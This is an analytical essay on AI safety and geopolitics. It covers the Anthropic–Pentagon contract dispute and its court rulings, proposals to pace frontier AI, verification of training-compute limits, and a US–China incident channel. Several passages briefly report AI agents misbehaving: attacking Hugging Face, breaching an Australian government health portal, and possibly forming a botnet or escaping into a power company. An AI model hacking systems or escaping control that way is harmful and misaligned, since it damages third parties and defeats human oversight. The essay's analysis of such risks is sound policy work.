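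Its leaders come mostly from government. Isaac Harris, the executive director, spent 23 years in the US Navy, advised the secretary of defence on China and technology security, and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, was previously acting secretary of commerce, and the director of research came from RAND. They know how the Pentagon buys equipment and how to talk to officers. The Center for AI Safety can offer them technical knowledge in return for access to decision-makers.

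The two halves of the organisation may have different aims. The Center for AI Safety has warned about military AI, whereas Harris worries that the national-security agencies will fall behind as laboratories advance rapidly. His institute is meant to help those agencies acquire and use frontier AI. Better testing could serve both aims, because an officer who understands a model's weaknesses can refuse to use it where it is likely to fail. But the AI Now Institute, which accuses safety organisations of making military AI easier to adopt, could see Harris's institute as confirmation. Advising the Pentagon against a purchase would be a useful sign of the new institute's independence.

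### People and money

Laboratories have hired former security officials, including Baker, a former acting under secretary of defence for policy, and Chhabra, who coordinated the Biden administration's technology competition with China. Both say their job is partly to help governments use AI and partly to warn them about its dangers. The laboratories gain staff who understand officials' concerns, and officials hear about new models from former colleagues.

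These hires bring ideas from each community to the other. Chhabra talks about China as a strategist would. He estimates that the United States leads China by six to nine months, and thinks the lead could be about 18 months if Chinese companies stopped distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers). He therefore supports export controls. His estimate needs independent confirmation, because Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. He also spent part of the podcast on alignment, and said officials ask him how to ensure that AI agents behave like professional intelligence or defence staff.

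The circle of people involved is small. Kahl, who worked with Baker at the Pentagon, introduced both guests as friends and former colleagues. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Zelikow's co-authors, is to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Such ties make it easier to pass on a warning quickly, but outsiders then have more trouble telling whether a company and an official agree because of the evidence or because they know each other.

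The Pentagon pays AI companies, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain the records.

Philanthropists pay for defence research. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million in 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics objected that a funder with close ties to leading AI companies was gaining influence over the rules for those companies.

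As with CNAS's *Off Target*, the grants make it harder to treat a defence think tank's warnings as independent support for the safety community's. But they don't show that the funder dictated anyone's conclusions.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had done more than most AI companies to win the Pentagon's trust before the two fell out in 2026. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says it was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He adds that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

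The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic had offered a special version of its model, Claude Gov, to national-security users since March 2025. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

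In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, for different reasons. Amodei said that today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human involvement, an objection that a more capable model would weaken. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help with research on making them reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, and a more capable model would strengthen that objection. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

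Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly observe how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

### The government's response

In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to the court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said, by the court's account, that the department had other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it.

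Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

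At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

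The Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat, but it had made itself dependent on Claude and the armed forces could not drop it at once. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported in March that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing campaign in Iran.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. By the time of the ruling, it had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

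The remaining issue was a lack of trust, which officials blamed on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin did not believe that officials really feared sabotage. The department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, and the government was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos.

The appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other law, declining in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against interfering with how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

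ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing tasks the department considered authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law depends on a company's actions, not its motives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates.

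The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It does not exclude Claude from the rest of the government. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work off Claude.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

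Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not softened its position by 20 November, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But the California court describes two much narrower limits, and Amodei's February statement lists operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude.

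### When the customer is a state

A company can usually watch for misuse and close the account of a customer who breaks its rules. Anthropic could not watch for misuse by the Pentagon, so its limits depended on the department keeping its promise. A stronger guarantee would require building the limits into the model or letting an independent inspector see how the armed forces use it. The Pentagon would probably resist either.

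A single supplier's refusal may also achieve little, because the military can go ahead with the same use if another company provides a similar model without conditions. The refusal may still cause delay, start a public argument, or leave the military with a worse model. It would have far more effect if all the leading developers set the same limits, but Hegseth told Anthropic that the others had never raised such concerns.

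A state can punish a supplier as well as replace it. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, while CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions in lost business. Another developer considering similar limits would have to take into account the risk of losses on that scale. Anthropic survived, and its shares went on sale in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, but a smaller company might have had to give in.

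The appeals court's majority relied partly on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning could make ordinary safety training grounds for suspicion. Anthropic also argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling extends a law against hostile foreigners to practically every government contractor. A later court might confine the decision to companies that openly dispute the terms of a contract, which would threaten safety training less.

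The Pentagon also has a serious argument that if a company can choose which lawful missions a model will carry out, its executives hold some of the power that voters gave to a government. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and the surveillance he cited is legal because legislators did not foresee what AI could do with purchased data. Congress could close that gap for every supplier at once, which would be more democratic and more reliable than a clause in one company's contract.

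In the year that Mythos and Fable were withdrawn, the government demanded stricter limits on public use of Anthropic's models and looser limits on military use. These demands are compatible, but they mean that researchers who work on misuse will find officials willing to work with them when the suspected misuser is a terrorist or a foreign state, and much less willing when it is the government itself.

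Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead of China, but the two sides still disagreed about who would decide how the military could use Claude.

### Secrecy

*Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), a forum post about the first military deals, compares the arrangement to the one-way mirror in an interrogation room. Security agencies can use everything that public researchers discover, but the public cannot see what the agencies build. The post draws on the history of cryptography, in which, once civilian research took off, America's National Security Agency kept its own advances secret and continued to learn from everyone else's.

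This is especially a problem for alignment researchers. Many of the methods that train a model to avoid harmful answers could also train it to give them, so a published improvement might help somebody build a secret model for cyberweapons or propaganda. The post also argues that safety advocates without security clearances will no longer know what the most advanced systems can do.

The court record supports part of this account, since even Anthropic, Claude's developer, could not see how the Pentagon used it. But the post says that secrecy makes it impossible to know whether agencies are building deliberately harmful models, so it can offer no evidence that they are. It also says that all the major developers, with a few exceptions it doesn't name, had quickly accepted the arrangement. Anthropic later refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and its lawsuit made many details public.

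Secrecy is more useful for some subjects than for others. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires classified data, and publishing the full results could help the wrong people. Companies can't do this work properly without the government, so secrecy is probably justified. But researchers can study a model's tendency to deceive supervisors or ignore instructions without intelligence about foreign enemies, and publishing the results lets other laboratories look for the same fault. If officials classify both kinds of work because they happen in the same building, safety research loses outside scrutiny for little benefit.

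### A movement that seeks influence

Grants to think tanks, jobs in government and limits on military customers can all look like attempts to gain power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) calls the safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, meant this as constructive criticism. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring people who share the community's concerns when hiring and making grants, and keeping research or model weights secret.

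Ngo acknowledges that nobody can achieve much without some power. But he thinks the safety community seeks it more than most advocacy groups, because its members feel unusual urgency, care a great deal about results, and focus on elites. Outsiders can't easily check their motives, and selfish people would often act the same way. Societies therefore tend to resist anyone who seems to be accumulating power, even when the stated reasons are good. Ngo expects struggles for power to get harder as more people realise how valuable control over AI is, since some of the newcomers will be very good at winning them.

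Ngo recommends work that people are less likely to see as a bid for control, such as informing the public or preventing any group from gaining too much power through AI. He thinks officials' competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI, because the evidence will persuade competent people in time. By this standard, training government testers is better than placing sympathisers in government. He warns most strongly against believing that it is one's job to ensure a good outcome, since this leads people to try to control everyone who might spoil the plan.

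A reader objected that Ngo had underestimated American politics. The reader argued that once AI became an important political issue, it was likely to divide the parties however modestly safety advocates behaved, and that only electoral reform would change that.

The Anthropic dispute partly supports each of them. Hegseth's remark that no supplier would hold a veto is the kind of resistance Ngo predicted, and the appeals court upheld the designation while accepting that the company meant well. Trump, on the other hand, called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" the day after its chief executive wrote about defeating America's autocratic adversaries.

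## Slowing down and cooperating with a rival

Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to decide what to do about China, so the slowdown proposals of 2026 are a practical test of whether the safety community neglects geopolitics. Employees of the leading companies made one such proposal in July, and Amodei made another in September.

### The July letter

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Notebookcheck, two nonprofits organised it, and the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies.

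Fortune (2026) quotes the signatories' view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried mainly about automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request and read it as a call to prepare for future coordination.

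The government had already shown that it could hold back a product. Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June, and Fortune reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These measures limit who can use a finished model, but the company can still train the next one as fast as it likes and use the restricted model to help.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports the signatories' argument that no single company or country can slow things down alone. That implies China would have to take part, but their request doesn't specify what China would get in return or what would happen to a country that cheated. These omissions are reasonable in a short letter, since governments can hardly negotiate a limit before they know how to check compliance.

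Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which any lab that slows down alone loses out to its rivals. A letter in which senior lab staff say they want the option of slowing down changes nothing in a true prisoner's dilemma, but it helps in a trust dilemma because each company can see that senior people at its rivals want that option too. Katzke and Futerman see the race between governments as a trust dilemma. However, the Chinese government learns much less from such a letter than the companies do, because a lab's chief scientist cannot commit the US government to anything.

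### How much time a lead can buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and said that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

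Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling advanced AI. He believes current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

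Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that in the second step of Amodei's plan, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to protect that lead by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, guarding better against model theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation.

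Some simple arithmetic shows how tight this limit is. Suppose American companies are L months ahead and slow to a fraction r of their normal speed, while Chinese companies continue as before. China draws level after

L / (1 − r) months.

By the time China catches up, the slowdown has gained the Americans as much time as their original lead. If they lead by eight months and progress at half speed, China catches up after 16 months, when the Americans are eight months behind where they would have been at full speed. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains no more time in total.

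Chhabra estimated the American lead at six to nine months, or about 18 months without distillation. Amodei wants a year or two. On those figures, he cannot get that much time unless distillation stops or China slows down too. His safety plan therefore depends on export controls, computer security and diplomacy, which makes it hard to accuse him of neglecting geopolitics.

The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but Chhabra's estimate suggests that it does. If Chinese companies partly learn from American models, they will have less to learn from when the Americans slow down. If their speed fell to three-quarters of normal, China would need 32 months to catch up, and the slowdown would gain 16 months. Stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead, but an American slowdown would then no longer slow China in this way, so the gains from the two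 measures can't simply be added together.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without people in charge) and to pace the frontier more generally. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He also described the third step more bluntly than in September, saying the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

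### Objections from Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown in September. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Two months later, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He said that AI had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful, but he did not answer Amodei's main worry that a country could win the race and then fail to control what it had built.

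Some politicians think Amodei asks for too little. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and wrote that this could not wait until 2027.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and says that a race for customers and investment among a handful of unregulated companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Limiting every company's pace could help the leader stay ahead. Amodei's turn to legislation partly meets this objection because Congress would set the limits, though companies would still lobby over them.

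The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded to the September essay by accusing Amodei, in a passage Alberto quotes, of wanting technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" to preserve American dominance. Even if this is wrong about his motives, his terms would not appeal to Beijing. He asks China to accept limits on its AI while the United States keeps it short of chips, so China would be agreeing to stay behind.

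Beijing seems to object to the terms of cooperation more than to cooperation itself. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that in May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries "should work together to promote the development and governance of AI". The statement doesn't commit China to anything, but it would be odd for the government to say this if it rejected cooperation on AI altogether.

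Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work for the National Security Council, thinks the state of the competition makes agreement difficult. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Stopping would put the American lead at risk and cost China its chance to close the gap. Tighter export controls might eventually convince China that it can't catch up, but they might also convince it that the United States will never bargain in good faith.

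### Would a Chinese lead be a grave danger?

Amodei justifies his limit on slowing down by claiming that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He also thinks democracies need enough military and technological strength to deter attack, but that Amodei asserts the danger without demonstrating it.

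His first complaint is that "leading in AI" could mean many things. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, and a lead might disappear with the next model release. He argues that a lead matters only if it lets one side do something to the other that it could not do before. China would have a serious advantage if it could break into American weapons systems and the Americans could neither detect nor repair the damage, but it would not have one just because its models ranked higher on a leaderboard.

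Bauschard also asks how a better model becomes military power. Amodei gives the example of drones controlled by AI, but somebody has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the battlefield. This is a good objection to treating a small lead in software as decisive. But if manufacturing matters so much, a country already good at making drones might need only a modest lead in AI to benefit from it.

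Bauschard then accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning elsewhere in the essay that AI could escape human control, but imagining it as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. Amodei partly addresses this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he says that Chinese projects would risk producing misaligned AI, and that even if they avoided it, they could dominate democracies militarily.

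That passage is weakest in its comparison with American companies, which Amodei says are "carefully preventing" these risks. The Hugging Face break-in counts against this, as it does against CNAS's claim about accidents in China, and Amodei admits in the same essay to similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Chinese developers may still be less careful, but to show it he would need evidence about how they work, such as their tests and their record of accidents.

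Bauschard also shares Palladium's worry that China might act first, perhaps by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI. Amodei wants to use an American lead to slow down, but that lead could give China a reason to act soon, unless China could see that the United States really was slowing down.

### Whether safety research can make agreement possible

Technical researchers' strongest reply to the charge of neglect is that rivals will keep to a limit only if they can check on each other, and that checking is partly a technical problem. On this view, a researcher who never reads about China may still be doing work that a treaty with China would need.

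Bucknall, Siddiqui and their co-authors examined how much of that work rivals could do together. They give several reasons why rivals have cooperated on technology before. Sometimes neither side can manage a danger alone, and sometimes the leading country benefits from sharing a safety device, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks for nuclear weapons. Rivals may also want to reduce uncertainty about each other's military activity, as under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory.

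American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017 China has been the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less. Their presidents first discussed AI at a summit only in 2023. Officials held a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and the presidents agreed on human control of nuclear weapons that November.

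Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in cooperating on safety research:

- It can make AI more capable everywhere. When developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, the model becomes both safer and more useful.
- It can help the rival more than the leader, either through the results or through access to people and equipment.
- It can expose secrets, as joint tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons might.
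- It can create openings for harm, for instance if one side hides a backdoor in software that both sides use.

Most of these dangers did not apply to the nuclear locks. The early designs were simple enough for American experts to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons, and adding a lock to a Soviet bomb did not make it more destructive.

After comparing four areas of research, Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. A protocol might set out how to run a safety test or report an accident, so sharing it would show a rival how to do the test without revealing the results. Verification almost has to be a joint effort, since neither government would trust a monitoring device that the other had designed in secret.

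Tests for dangerous knowledge about weapons look much less suitable for cooperation between rivals, because the questions could reveal secrets. Jointly built computer systems could be sabotaged. Each government could still do this work at home and tell the other which methods it found useful.

Bucknall and colleagues study the risks of cooperation in each area. They deliberately leave the benefits to later research and don't claim to have found the best areas for cooperation. A project that is safe to share because it reveals little may also have few benefits.

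The reply also covers less of the field than it appears to. A method for making models more honest does not help an American inspector find out what is happening in a Chinese data centre. Alignment research can still help diplomacy by giving both governments good evidence that a system is dangerous. But researchers who want credit for making treaties possible should be able to say which treaty commitment their work would help verify.

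### Checking a limit on training

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a single model. An inspector could estimate the size of a training run by multiplying four numbers:

chips × calculations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds.

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second and running at 40 per cent of capacity. It would do about 7 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days and reach the limit on day 145. An inspector who knows only the number of chips cannot tell whether the company continued training the model on day 101 or released it and began serving customers.

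To verify compliance, inspectors therefore need to know how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, and what they are being used for. To count the chips, inspectors could start from the sales records of the few companies that make them. Chips in large data centres are hard to hide because the centres use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

One way to check a developer's account of its training is to have it save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data. An inspector picks a short stretch of training at random and repeats it, starting from the saved copy. If the developer has told the truth, the result matches the next saved copy. The inspector can then compare the total computing in the records with the number of chips the developer has, and ask what any spare chips were doing.

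An inspector who can repeat the training can also steal the model, so the check would have to run on a sealed computer that reports only whether the records match. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it. Building such a computer, and chips that accurately log their own work, is an example of safety research that would directly help diplomacy.

Small gaps in the count could also matter a great deal. If a country had a million such chips and inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, the missing 50,000 could reach the limit in 58 days. Chips already smuggled would be especially hard to find. A developer might also spread a run over several smaller sites.

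A fixed limit would also go out of date. If better methods each year halved the number of calculations needed to train a given model, after three years a developer could stay within the limit while training a model that would once have taken eight times as many calculations. And the limit would not cover everything that worries Amodei, because thousands of copies of a finished model could do AI research or attack a company's network without anyone training a new one.

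Amodei's embedded evaluators could fill some of these gaps, because people inside a company can see how it works as well as how many chips it uses. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. This may work well within one country, but a rival's evaluator with an employee's access would be hard to distinguish from a spy, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to admit one. It might be more realistic for each country to supervise its own companies and let the other check a few facts about chips and electricity.

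From all of this, a government would learn only that somebody had broken the limit. The two sides would still need to agree on what to do next, which is not a technical problem.

### The incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about accidents but have not negotiated a limit on training. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that a "protocol" would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere.

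Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that negotiators then proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the two-day summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. But the White House announced both the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

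InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the announcement of a US-China communication channel for AI incidents gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify a call or what information each side would share.

Experts interviewed by VOA supplied some of these details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to call. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to justify a call, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

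Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says news of either should quickly reach both leaders if it affected nuclear command systems.

The receiving government may not know which of Sisson's two kinds it is dealing with. A call from Washington saying that an American AI agent has escaped into a Chinese power company could be a genuine warning or a cover story for an attack. Participants in RAND's exercise on rogue AI wanted a back channel to Beijing for this situation. The channel would be most useful if each side had already reported a few minor incidents truthfully, so that the other had some reason to believe a report of a major one.

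The channel also connects only two countries. VOA mentions that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia, and Australia would need another way to learn of the next such breach.

### From September to the Shenzhen summit

In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. This is close to the work on protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

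Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi nevertheless met warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

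The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is much broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer. VOA points out that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

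An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes would satisfy a requirement for human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council supports the principle of human involvement but warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He says China's armed forces want AI because it would let them decide faster than an enemy. He also says concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war are still lacking. Officials would need such scenarios to decide where a person must intervene, and safety researchers could help write them.

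Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and talks on AI could quickly become harder if they don't extend it.

### Shared interest or tactical talk

The two governments have been willing to discuss three of the five problems on RAND's list. Bessent's protocol on non-state actors deals with amateurs who might build weapons, the incident channel deals largely with AI that acts by itself, and the understanding on military decisions and the work on crisis communications deal with instability. There is no sign of cooperation on the other two problems, wonder weapons and broad shifts in power, where the chip restrictions are an attempt to win.

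This pattern makes sense if the two governments have a narrow shared interest. Neither gains if a terrorist builds a pathogen, a runaway agent shuts down a hospital, or a false alarm starts a war, but each would like to be stronger than the other. They may also disagree about how to deal with the dangers they share. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He therefore treats the rival's models as part of the danger that the two countries are supposed to manage together.

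A more cynical explanation is that promising to cooperate benefits both leaders. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that China badly needs to stop the escalating export controls and sees Trump as its best hope. Promising to cooperate on AI is an easy way to keep him friendly. Trump can present a hotline as an achievement while refusing any limit on American companies. Neither leader has yet had to give up chips or weapons, or delay AI development.

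These promises require so little that it is hard to choose between the two explanations. A government would probably start with a hotline whether it sincerely feared AI accidents or only wanted good headlines. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, but that the talks could still help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

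On balance, the events are weak evidence that both governments want to avoid surprises, but they do not support the idea that either wants to slow down. Amodei welcomed the hotline as a step towards his third goal, but a country can report every accident promptly and still develop AI as fast as it can.

Better evidence would come from steps that are politically uncomfortable for the two governments. For example, the United States and China could each require their companies to report serious incidents, accepting some embarrassment at home to support the channel between them. The best evidence would be a call in which one government admitted to an accident that the other had not yet noticed.
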